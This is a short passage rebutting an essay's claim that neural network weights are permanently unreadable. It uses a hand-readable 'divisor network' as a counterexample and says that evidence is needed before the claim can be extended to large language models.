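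The essay claims that there is nothing to read in the weights, in the sense of what they represent rather than what they do, and that this opacity is permanent, not just a shortcoming of current methods. The divisor network is a counterexample to the general claim, because one can read its weights as steps in a subtraction. Anyone who can read them this way in the written file can also do so in an identical trained file. The claim is more plausible for the single weights of a large language model, but supporting it there takes evidence about how that model turned out, not just the fact that gradient descent trained it.
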